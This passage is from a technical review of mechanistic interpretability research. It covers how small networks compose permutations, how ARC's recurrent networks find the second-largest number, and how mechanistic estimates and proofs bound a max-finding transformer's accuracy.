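A positive output means that item 5 is not first, but an output of zero is ambiguous because ReLU turns negative sums into zero. Of the 25 combinations of positions, 15 give an output of zero, and item 5 is first in only five of those. A second neuron with all signs reversed outputs 4 in the last row of the table, and both neurons output zero only when item 5 is first.

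When such a neuron is active, it lowers the logits of answers that put item 5 first, relative to those of the other answers. A set of 25 detectors, one for each item in each position, can identify the composite because every wrong answer has at least two items in the wrong place. The detectors therefore lower the logit of every wrong answer relative to that of the right one.

Other neurons use less obvious subgroups. Stander and colleagues first saw the pattern in a neuron whose values clustered on the six cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. They then searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ and all 1,455 subgroups of $S_6$ for the best match to each neuron, measuring how much the neuron's values vary within cosets relative to their overall variation. This ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons, and below one in a million for most of those. Every network also had at least two neurons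 for the sign, which use the subgroup of even permutations.

In an ablation test on the 128 networks for $S_5$, removing the few neurons that don't fit the coset pattern (those with a ratio of 1 or more) left the accuracy of 126 networks unchanged. The other two still reached 98% and 99%.

### Causal tests that could not decide between the accounts

Stander and colleagues then changed the trained $S_5$ networks to test predictions of the coset account. The detectors depend on pairs of numbers that cancel to zero, and they still cancel if both signs are reversed but not if only one is. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make each detector more reliable, since it would then respond to negative sums as well. Noise that raises the sums should do more damage than noise that lowers them, because raising them activates detectors that should be inactive.

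All the predictions were correct, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found the same pattern in a task where the coset account cannot apply. They trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 53, so that 52 + 1 gives 0. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, which give no useful cosets. Mean accuracies over 128 networks for each task were as follows.

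| Change to the trained network | Composition in $S_5$ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The coset account passed tests that could have refuted it, which is some evidence for it, but the tests don't favour it over other mechanisms in which two numbers cancel. Stander and colleagues found the absolute-value result especially hard to explain without cosets, because the loss on $S_5$ fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Wu and colleagues gave a simpler explanation. ReLU of a number $x$ equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, and the $x/2$ terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value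 therefore roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of a network that is already right.

The published causal results cover only $S_5$. For $S_6$ the coset account rests mainly on the values that the neurons take.

### Why both readings fit the same weights

The detector for item 5 shows how both groups could be right about the weights. Its five numbers form a column $w = (-4,-2,0,2,4)$. The number it receives from $a$ is row 5 of the matrix $P(a)$ multiplied by $w$, because that row has its single 1 at the position of item 5. The number from $b$ is minus the product of $w$ with column 1 of $P(b)$. Both are weighted sums of matrix entries, as the representation account requires, and both take one value per coset. The entries of $w$ add up to zero, so the part of the permutation matrices that is the same for every permutation contributes nothing, and only the standard representation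 remains.

The logits are ambiguous for the same reason. Two permutations of five items share a coset of the relevant kind for each position where they agree, and the trace counts the same agreements. Stander and colleagues proved that, for suitable subgroups, the logits of a network that counts shared cosets correlate with the trace scores. The coset account therefore also predicts the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues found.

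Stander and colleagues raised further objections to the representation account. Except for the sign, they found no table of representation matrices in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. The account also does not explain why neurons take so few distinct values. Neurons that detect the same coset had similar effects on the logits, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was near zero for neurons of different but equivalent subgroups, even though they often shared a representation. This suggests that cosets describe what individual neurons do better than representations.

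In the coset account, the values that a neuron assigns to cosets could in general mix several representations. In the trained networks, however, they always combined so that only one representation remained, and Stander and colleagues could not explain why.

### How the detectors carry out the multiplication

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons are related through what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. The standard representation of $S_5$ has a ρ-set of five vectors, one per item. A complete circuit for this set has 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of vectors, and all of them use the same column of numbers $w$.

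For five items, the circuit can be written in terms of positions. Let $p_i$ be the position where $a$ puts item $i$, and $b_j$ the position from which $b$ takes its $j$-th item. The neuron for item $i$ in position $j$ and the logit of a candidate $c$ are, up to scale and a constant,

$$N_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{p_i}-w_{b_j}),\qquad \text{logit}(c)=-\sum_j N_{c_j,j}.$$

If $c$ is the true composite, its $j$-th item is the one that $a$ put in position $b_j$. Both terms in each difference are then equal, so all the neurons in the sum output 0 and the logit is 0. For any other candidate, the differences add up to zero because each of the two terms takes every entry of $w$ exactly once. If the entries of $w$ are distinct, some differences are nonzero, so at least one is positive and the logit is negative, which leaves the true composite with the highest logit.

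This also solves the problem of ambiguous zeros. A single detector misses negative differences, but a wrong candidate can't have only negative differences, so the full set of 25 neurons needs no partners with reversed signs.

With three items and $w = (-1,0,1)$, the nine neurons give these scores for the example with $a = (2,3,1)$ and $b = (2,1,3)$.

| Candidate | Trace score | Score from the neurons |
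|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 0 | −2 |

The two columns have the same winner and correlate strongly, but they are different functions. The outputs of the neurons form the matrix $P(a)\,M\,P(b)$, where $M$ is a fixed table of the values $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k-w_l)$. Part of $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and this part contributes a multiple of $P(a)P(b)$, the product that Chughtai and colleagues recovered. The rest of $M$ adds terms that make the scores deviate from the trace. A researcher can therefore extract the product matrix from the hidden layer as a whole, even though each neuron only compares two cosets.

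The size of the circuits also explains the preference for the standard representation. The other representation of the same dimension reverses the sign of the vectors for odd permutations, so the smallest set of vectors that its matrices only shuffle has ten members, the original five and their negatives. A complete circuit then needs 100 neurons instead of 25, which is most of a hidden layer of 128. Across all the representations of $S_5$, Chughtai and colleagues measured how often networks learned each one, and the frequencies follow the size of the smallest such set, not the dimension.

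Wu and colleagues proved that a number a neuron receives from one permutation fits this scheme exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the entries of one irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets. But neither description specifies how the neurons must fit together. Under the coset account, for instance, the numbers could cancel for the target coset and also nearly cancel for many others, which would make a poor detector. The coset account also leaves out the output bias, which supplies the constant term in the trained networks' sign calculation.

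### What the combined account leaves unexplained

Wu and colleagues checked their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The proof guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them but nothing for about half, although all the networks were accurate. Proofs based only on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat that as strong evidence against the coset explanation, since a proof can fail because it makes overly cautious assumptions about details the explanation leaves out.

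Many of the networks without a guarantee deviated from the circuit in one of two ways. In some, the column $w$ varied across neurons. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, some of the pairs had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral. All these networks still had neurons that belonged to a single representation and were constant on cosets, so neither property is enough to show that a network uses the complete circuit.

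Work from 2026 has moved from analyzing trained networks to predicting what they learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that compose a sequence of group elements. Its theory predicts that networks learn representations with smaller matrices first, and that this preference grows with the length of the sequence. The effect is slight with only two elements, which could be why Chughtai and colleagues saw no strict order. Matrix size alone can't explain why networks prefer one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ to the other, but the number of neurons in a complete circuit can.

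*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also studies training. Its experiments on groups where the order of composition matters use a group with 21 elements, for which networks have to learn representations by 3 × 3 matrices with complex entries. Wu and colleagues described the circuit in detail for groups such as $S_5$, whose representations need only real numbers, and had only preliminary results for the complex case. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses composition in $S_5$ as a control task, to check whether a constraint that suits modular addition speeds up learning in general. It takes the expectation that $S_5$ needs higher-dimensional structure from the earlier analyses and does not reexamine the circuits.

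The original dispute therefore remains, but it is narrower. Chughtai and colleagues describe the hidden layer as a matrix multiplier, while Stander and colleagues deny that it multiplies matrices at all, except for the sign. In a network with the complete circuit, the matrix product is present but mixed with other terms, and the two accounts differ largely in whether they describe the whole layer or its individual neurons. For the $S_5$ networks that lack the complete circuit, no published analysis appears to have established how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

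## Recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

The networks that compose permutations have tens of thousands of weights, and researchers still haven't fully explained some of them. ARC released its *AlgoZoo* collection in January 2026 to test whether anyone can fully explain much smaller networks. The collection contains four families of recurrent networks and transformers, each with a different task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

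Finding the second-largest number in a list takes more memory than finding the largest. In the list 7, 3, 9, 4, the 7 is the largest number until the network reads the 9, and then it is the second-largest. The network reads each number only once and carries only its hidden state from one step to the next, so the hidden state must still encode the position of the 7 after the 9 arrives. After the last number, the network outputs one logit per position.

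ARC measures accuracy on lists of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. It has analyzed three of these networks in detail and used the results to write better ones by hand.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | List length | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the handcrafted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
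| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

ARC considers the first network fully explained and the second more or less explained. It has not managed to explain the third.

### What counts as an explanation

ARC judges an explanation by the mechanistic estimate it yields, a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from the weights. Sampling, the usual way to measure accuracy, involves running the network on random lists and counting the right answers, which requires no knowledge of how the network works. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function of $n$ bits. Suppose the only available argument about the function's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the function returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling gives an average of 1. The mechanistic estimate has to be $100/2^n$, because only those 100 outputs are known and there is no known structural reason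 for the others to be 1.

A mechanistic estimate can treat parts of a calculation as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them, so it doesn't have to be a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares this to estimating that one in ten decimal digits of π is a zero, which nobody has proved.

Some mechanistic estimates are useless. For example, if a network chooses between ten positions, anyone can guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore measures an estimate's quality in two ways.

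One measure is the error of a method's estimate for a given amount of computation, compared with the error from sampling. Running the 432-weight network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so sampling ten thousand lists takes about 29 million and estimates the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method matches sampling if its estimate is at least as close with the same amount of computation.

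ARC conjectures that this is possible for every network, given a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's description. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. An explanation could meet the requirement just by including the accuracy, so ARC requires good answers on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The argument for the conjecture is that a result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure. Suppose a simple calculation puts a circuit's average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The difference might arise because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation can include. Or the output might depend on only ten input bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their combinations. The explanation then has to include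 which ten bits matter, and the method can check all 1,024 combinations in less time than the samples would take.

This does not show how to find the explanation. In another version of ARC's conjecture, the search may take only about as much computation as training did. Neither version is fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

ARC's main practical interest is in events too rare to sample. If an event requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$, and sampling it directly would take about $10^{18}$ attempts. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability with about a million samples and multiply the results.

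### Surprise accounting

ARC's other measure is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how many coincidences remain unexplained. A check that had an even chance of failing costs one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of $1/2^k$ costs $k$ bits. The total is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts what had to turn out right within the explanation, and the second counts what is still surprising to someone who accepts the explanation.

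ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, each combination is a separate coincidence, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the remaining surprise to $256 \log_2(4/3)$, about 106 bits. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always TRUE. Confirming this takes 23 checks of the gates and leaves nothing to explain, for a total of 23 bits.

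There is probably no shorter explanation, because the circuit's designer chose one half at random and built the other half as its opposite. ARC counts a trained network as fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the bits of optimization, a measure of how narrowly training had to select the weights. The bits of optimization cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

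Both measures differ from the usual aim of interpretability, which is to help a person understand the network. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long and unreadable as the network itself. Even a clear description of an algorithm fails ARC's standard if it doesn't lead to a good estimate.

### The 10-weight network

For a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's handcrafted network finds it with two neurons, $u$ and $v$, whose weights are all 1 or −1. Both neurons start at zero, and each number $z$ that the network reads changes them to

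$$\text{new } u=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-u+v),\qquad \text{new } v=\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v-z).$$

At the end, the logit is $u-v$ for the first position and $v-u$ for the second. The network processes the lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) as follows.

| | List (3, 1) | List (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first number | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sums at the second step, before ReLU | (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2) | (−1 + 3, 1 − 3) = (2, −2) |
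| State after the second number | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Logits | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Predicted position | second | first |

For a list $(x, y)$, the first neuron stores $x$ if it is positive, and the second neuron stores $-x$ if $x$ is negative. After the second number, the state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, and the logits for $x$ and $y$ are $y-x$ and $x-y$. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher logit.

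In the trained network, the weights have the same signs but different sizes. After rescaling, which makes the input weights exactly 1 and −1, the recurrent weights are

$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-a&b\\c&-d\end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ and $d$ are positive and at most 1, and $b$ and $c$ are at least 1. Suppose that $x$ is positive. The two neurons then hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-ax)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx-y)$. Let $\Delta$ be the second logit minus the first, which should be positive when $y$ is the smaller number. The first neuron lowers $\Delta$ by some factor $P$ times its value, and the second raises it by some factor $Q$ times its value. This gives three regions.

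| Range of $y$ | Active neurons | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $ax$ | second | $Q(cx-y)$ |
| Between $ax$ and $cx$ | both | $(Pa+Qc)\,x-(P+Q)\,y$ |
| Above $cx$ | first | $P(ax-y)$ |

Because $a$ is at most 1 and $c$ is at least 1, $y$ is smaller than $x$ when it is below $ax$, and larger than $x$ when it is above $cx$. $\Delta$ is correctly positive in the first case and negative in the second. The network can make mistakes only in the middle region, where $x$ and $y$ are close together. There it is exactly right only if $Pa+Qc$ equals $P+Q$. The handcrafted network has no middle region because its $a$ and $c$ are both 1.

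A negative $x$ gives three more regions of the same kind, with $b$ and $d$ in place of $a$ and $c$. The network thus has six regions, and its accuracy depends on two near-equalities. ARC found that both hold to within about one part in $2^{11}$.

The error rate follows from this figure. If $Pa+Qc$ is larger than $P+Q$ by one part in 2,048, the network still orders 3 and 3.002 correctly but gets 3 and 3.001 wrong. On a plane with axes $x$ and $y$, the mistakes lie in a thin wedge between the line $y=x$ and the line where $\Delta$ is zero. The angle between the two lines is about half of 1/2,048 radians. There is one wedge for positive $x$ and one for negative $x$, and random pairs of normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore about

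$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the rate that ARC measured. Estimating the accuracy this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists, while the calculation takes only a handful of operations.

ARC's surprise count for this explanation is about 40 bits.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
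| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, 11 bits each | 22 |

The four checks of the outer regions already follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights. In the region above $cx$, for example, the coefficients are $Pa$ and $P$, and $Pa$ is smaller whenever $a$ is below 1. A stricter count would leave these checks out and give about 36 bits. With either count, more than half of the surprise comes from the two near-equalities. Training probably had to optimize for these, since the network would make far more mistakes without them. ARC therefore thinks the total plausibly matches the amount of optimization, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

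### The 32-weight network

Checking every region works for two numbers but becomes impractical for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each region adds computation and surprise, and the total soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights. By ARC's standard, a complete list of regions would then no longer count as an explanation of the network, even though it would still be correct.

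ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the network with four neurons and three numbers. The handcrafted network for two numbers has a symmetry in which reversing the signs of both numbers swaps its two neurons and its two logits, so checking the positive values of $x$ also covers the negative ones. A network for three numbers could have a similar symmetry, because the second-largest of three numbers is also the second-smallest and so stays second-largest when all the signs are reversed.

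The symmetries of a trained network are only approximate, so relying on them introduces some error. ARC's notes on this network, by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton, include two mechanistic estimates that use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. ARC reports that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less understands the network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network.

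The analysis also led to a handcrafted network that makes mistakes on about 1 in 10,000 lists, compared with about 150 in 10,000 for the trained network. Someone who knew only the ideal algorithm would therefore predict almost perfect accuracy and miss nearly all of the trained network's mistakes.

### A running maximum in two neurons

The network for ten numbers has 16 neurons, and each can be active or inactive at every step. That rules out checking all the regions, so ARC looked for small groups of neurons that compute something recognizable. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. They receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and their rescaled weights are close to whole numbers:

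$$\text{new } n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4),\qquad \text{new } n_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4).$$

Let $s$ be the sum $n_2+n_4$ before the network reads $x$. Neither neuron can be negative, so the new value of $n_2$ is simply $s$. The new value of $n_4$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-s)$. Their new sum is

$$s+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-s)=\max(s,x).$$

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it, so their sum is the largest number so far. On the list 2, 5, 3, the two neurons take these values:

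| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Because the state starts at zero, the sum equals the maximum of zero and all the numbers so far. If every number is negative, the sum stays at zero.

### Maxima that leave one number out

Neurons 6, 7 and 1 use the running maximum to compute what the maximum would be without one particular number. To a good approximation, their values after the network reads $x$ are

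$$\begin{aligned}\text{new } n_6&=\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x),\\ \text{new } n_7&=\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x),\\ \text{new } n_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x).\end{aligned}$$

Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(m-x)=\max(m,x)-x$, each neuron holds a maximum minus the latest number, $x$. Neuron 7's maximum covers the whole list so far. Neuron 6's maximum leaves out the number just before $x$, because neuron 6 gets its information only from neuron 2, which doesn't yet include that number.

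Neuron 1 holds the maximum without the number two places behind the latest. Before the new step, $n_2+n_4$ is the full maximum. Neurons 6 and 7 have the same number subtracted from them, so it cancels in $n_6-n_7$, leaving the change in the maximum when one number is left out. Adding this change to the full maximum gives the maximum without that number. The network reads another number as the result reaches neuron 1, so the omitted number goes from one place behind the latest to two.

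The example 2, 5, 3, 1 shows how the omitted number moves along the list. The last two columns add the latest number back to give the maxima themselves.

| Number read | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 | Maximum from neuron 6 | Maximum from neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3, leaving out the 5 | 5, leaving out the 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5, leaving out the 3 | 3, leaving out the 5 |

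The maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and then it equals the second-largest number. Neuron 6 provides this value after the 3, and neuron 1 provides it after the 1. The difference between neurons indicates how long ago the network read the largest number.

ARC extended the pattern to a handcrafted network with 22 hidden neurons, which computes all ten of these maxima for a list of ten numbers. The maxima alone don't determine the position of the second-largest number. For example, the lists 2, 5, 3, 1 and 3, 5, 2, 1 both give the maxima 5, 3, 5, 5, but the second-largest number is third in one list and first in the other. The final state must therefore contain more information about the order of the numbers.

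Some of the handcrafted network's mistakes may come from the zero in the running maximum. About 1.1% of random lists of ten numbers have fewer than two positive entries. The second-largest number in those lists is negative, so it never appears in the maxima.

### Why the 432-weight network remains unexplained

ARC gives three reasons why this explanation is incomplete. It covers only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small groups. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handcrafted network. Finally, the analysis rounds the weights to whole numbers and ignores the resulting errors, which grow for neurons that depend on several others.

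As a result, ARC has no good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. The handcrafted network's 99% is a poor substitute because it is 3.7 percentage points too high. Estimating the accuracy by running the trained network on only about 33 random lists would typically give an error of that size.

ARC expects a solution will need to combine the analysis of neuron groups with the checking of regions that worked for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm will need to carry out most of both. It has posted a public challenge to find a method that matches sampling on this network.

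To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with random changes to the weights. The changes should be large enough to alter the accuracy, so that a method that always outputs 95.3% would fail. A better but more demanding test uses networks trained from different seeds. *AlgZoo* includes five such networks with the same design, which ARC has not analyzed.

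### What readers found

Two readers of ARC's announcement studied the 432-weight network and posted their results as forum comments. Nobody appears to have reviewed these results formally, but they cover parts of the network that ARC had not explained.

One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. What each receives from the previous hidden state is close to

$$\alpha(\delta)\,M+\beta(\delta)\,\max(S,0),$$

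where $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ is the second-largest, and $\delta$ is the number of steps since the largest arrived. Each neuron has its own coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend only on $\delta$. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these values overall, though only about 95% for some subsets.

ARC's circuit predicts this form for three of the four neurons. Neuron 6 receives the maximum excluding the latest number, which is $\max(S,0)$ if the latest number is the largest and $M$ otherwise. For neuron 1, this switch happens one step later, and neuron 7 always receives $M$. Neuron 8 is not part of ARC's circuit, so the fit adds something new there. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the coefficients, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

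When the other reader set every number in each list except the two largest to zero, the network answered correctly every time. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy, which suggests that the 11 unexplained neurons also contribute to the network's performance.

On the simplified lists, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list. The output weights convert the final angle into a position, much as the angle of a clock hand shows elapsed time. This explains how a network without a counter can output a number's position in the list.

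The network also has to tell the two largest numbers apart. If they are in positions 3 and 7, the right answer is 3 when the second-largest comes first and 7 when the largest does. The reader found that the final states for these two cases differ by an offset about a quarter as large as the main spiral. The offset raises the logit for the second-largest number's position and lowers the logit for the largest's.

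A commenter then asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. In response, the reader worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once the active neurons are fixed, each step is multiplication by a matrix, and the remaining steps combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions.

These matrices differ greatly between the two orders. The reader compared their spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue, which indicates roughly whether repeated multiplication makes a state fade or grow. It was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest came first. Three directions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation in the logits when the largest came first, while a single direction accounted for 87% to 93% when the second-largest did. The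 main spiral has the same shape in both orders, and it is unclear how such different matrices produce it.

The simplified lists are useful for finding the mechanism but not for estimating accuracy, because the network makes no mistakes on them but gets 4.7% of ordinary lists wrong. Those mistakes must involve the smaller numbers removed from the simplified lists, and a mechanistic estimate of accuracy has to predict how often the mistakes occur.

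### Mechanistic estimates for random networks

No published method appears to have met ARC's challenge. The closest progress is on untrained feed-forward networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the average output of such a network without running it on any input. They describe the values in each layer with a few statistics and use the weights to work out how these statistics change from one layer to the next.

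The maximum of three random numbers is a small example of the idea. If $x$ and $y$ are standard normal numbers, $x-y$ is normal with variance 2, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ averages $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.564. The maximum of the two is $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, and $y$ averages zero, so the maximum also averages 0.564, with variance 0.682. Adding a third number repeats the calculation, but the maximum of two normal numbers is not normal. Treating it as normal gives an average of 0.848 for the maximum of three. The exact value is 0.846, and sampling would typically need about 300,000 lists to come that close.

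Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reduce the remaining error by also tracking higher-order cumulants. Cumulants are a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. The later ones are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values in a layer depart from normal. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. At some budgets, it needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

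The 432-weight network is a much harder case for the method, which works best when a network has many more neurons per layer than layers. The researchers conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of layers to neurons, and this network has ten steps and only 16 neurons. It also uses the same weights at every step, whereas the theory assumes new random weights in each layer.

In a random network, the simplest departures from a normal distribution matter most. Training can make a few complicated ones just as important, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains. ARC hopes to supply the method with extra information about which departures to track, and to update this information after each training step, but has not yet shown that this works.

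ARC has since launched a competition with the contest platform AIcrowd to improve these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. It too starts with random networks. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

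## A one-layer transformer that picks the largest number, and proofs of its accuracy

ARC's recurrent networks have to store earlier numbers, but an attention head processes the whole list at once and can find the largest number in one step. The QK circuit gives each number a score that rises with its size, so most of the attention goes to the largest number. The OV circuit then raises the logit of whichever number the head attends to.

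Suppose the numbers in the list 9, 7, 7 have scores of 5, 3 and 3. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 20.1 and 20.1, so softmax gives weights of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. If full attention to a number adds 10 to that number's logit, the logit of 9 rises by 7.87. The two 7s together raise the logit of 7 by 2.13, so the network correctly predicts 9. If the scores fell with size, the network would find the minimum instead, though Gatmiry and colleagues found that two-layer transformers can also find it another way.

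### How far ahead the largest number must be

Let the top score be $m$ higher than the scores of $n$ equal rivals. The largest number then receives the weight

$$\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+n},$$

which is more than half exactly when $e^m > n$, or $m > \log n$. In the example, the lead is 2 and $\log 2$ is 0.69. A lead of 2 is enough against up to seven rivals, because $e^2$ is 7.39. Against eight 7s, the 9 would get only 48% of the attention.

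If attention scores depend only on a number's size, entries with equal scores are copies of the same number, and all their attention adds to one logit. With eight 7s, this simple network would therefore answer 7 instead of the largest number. Attention to different smaller numbers goes to separate logits, so the largest number can still have the highest logit with less than half of the attention.

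To receive at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the top score must lead its $n$ rivals by $\log\big(n(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\big)$. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) derives the same expression for the smallest range of scores that allows such sharp attention. For 99% of the attention, the lead must be 5.7 against three rivals and 11.5 against a thousand.

Trained weights limit how far apart the scores can be, so every such network fails on long enough lists. If the scores span a range of 6, for example, no number can get more attention weight than 404 or more others combined. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that for any fixed range, the attention weight on each item shrinks in inverse proportion to the list's length. They also trained a network with one attention head to find the maximum in sets of up to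 16 items. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but became more even as the sets grew.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), the accuracy of ordinary softmax attention on this task falls from 99.2% on the smallest sets to 24.1% on the largest. Lowering the temperature, which multiplies all the scores by a constant, raises accuracy on the largest sets only to 43.4%. A larger multiplier widens the gap between the top score and the others, even if the top score belongs to the wrong item.

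Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found that softmax networks misjudge items by a few thousandths of the full range. Such errors rarely matter among 16 items but often do among thousands, where the items are closer together. Mohsenvand's alternative compares items in pairs, counts how many others outrank each one, and picks the item that none outranks. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets of every size up to 16,384. However, the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of items.

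### The circuit in 151 trained networks

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained networks to find the largest of $K$ numbers, a task they call Max-of-K. Their main experiments use $K = 4$ and whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. It represents each number as a vector with 32 entries and gives its answer at the last position.

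The researchers trained 151 such networks from different seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, or 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible ones. Tested on every possible list, the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

All of them use the circuit described above. The query comes from the last number in the list, but the rows of the QK table are almost identical, so the last number hardly affects the scores. The researchers confirmed this with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns ordered by strength. The first pattern was about 620 times as strong as the second.

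In this pattern, the score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. This lead is only just enough for lists of four. In a list of one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets more than half the attention only if its score leads by more than $\log 3$, which is 1.10. Here it gets 53%. With a fourth 39 and the same scores, it would get less than half.

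For every number above about 6, the largest entry in its row of the OV table is the one for its own logit. The networks don't reliably copy the numbers from 0 to 6, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists contain no number above 6. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

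### Proving accuracy with fewer cases

Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network across all possible lists. Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design, and a record of that calculation on the trained weights. The record makes up almost all of the proof, so they measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations. They left it to future work to prove that computer rounding errors are harmless.

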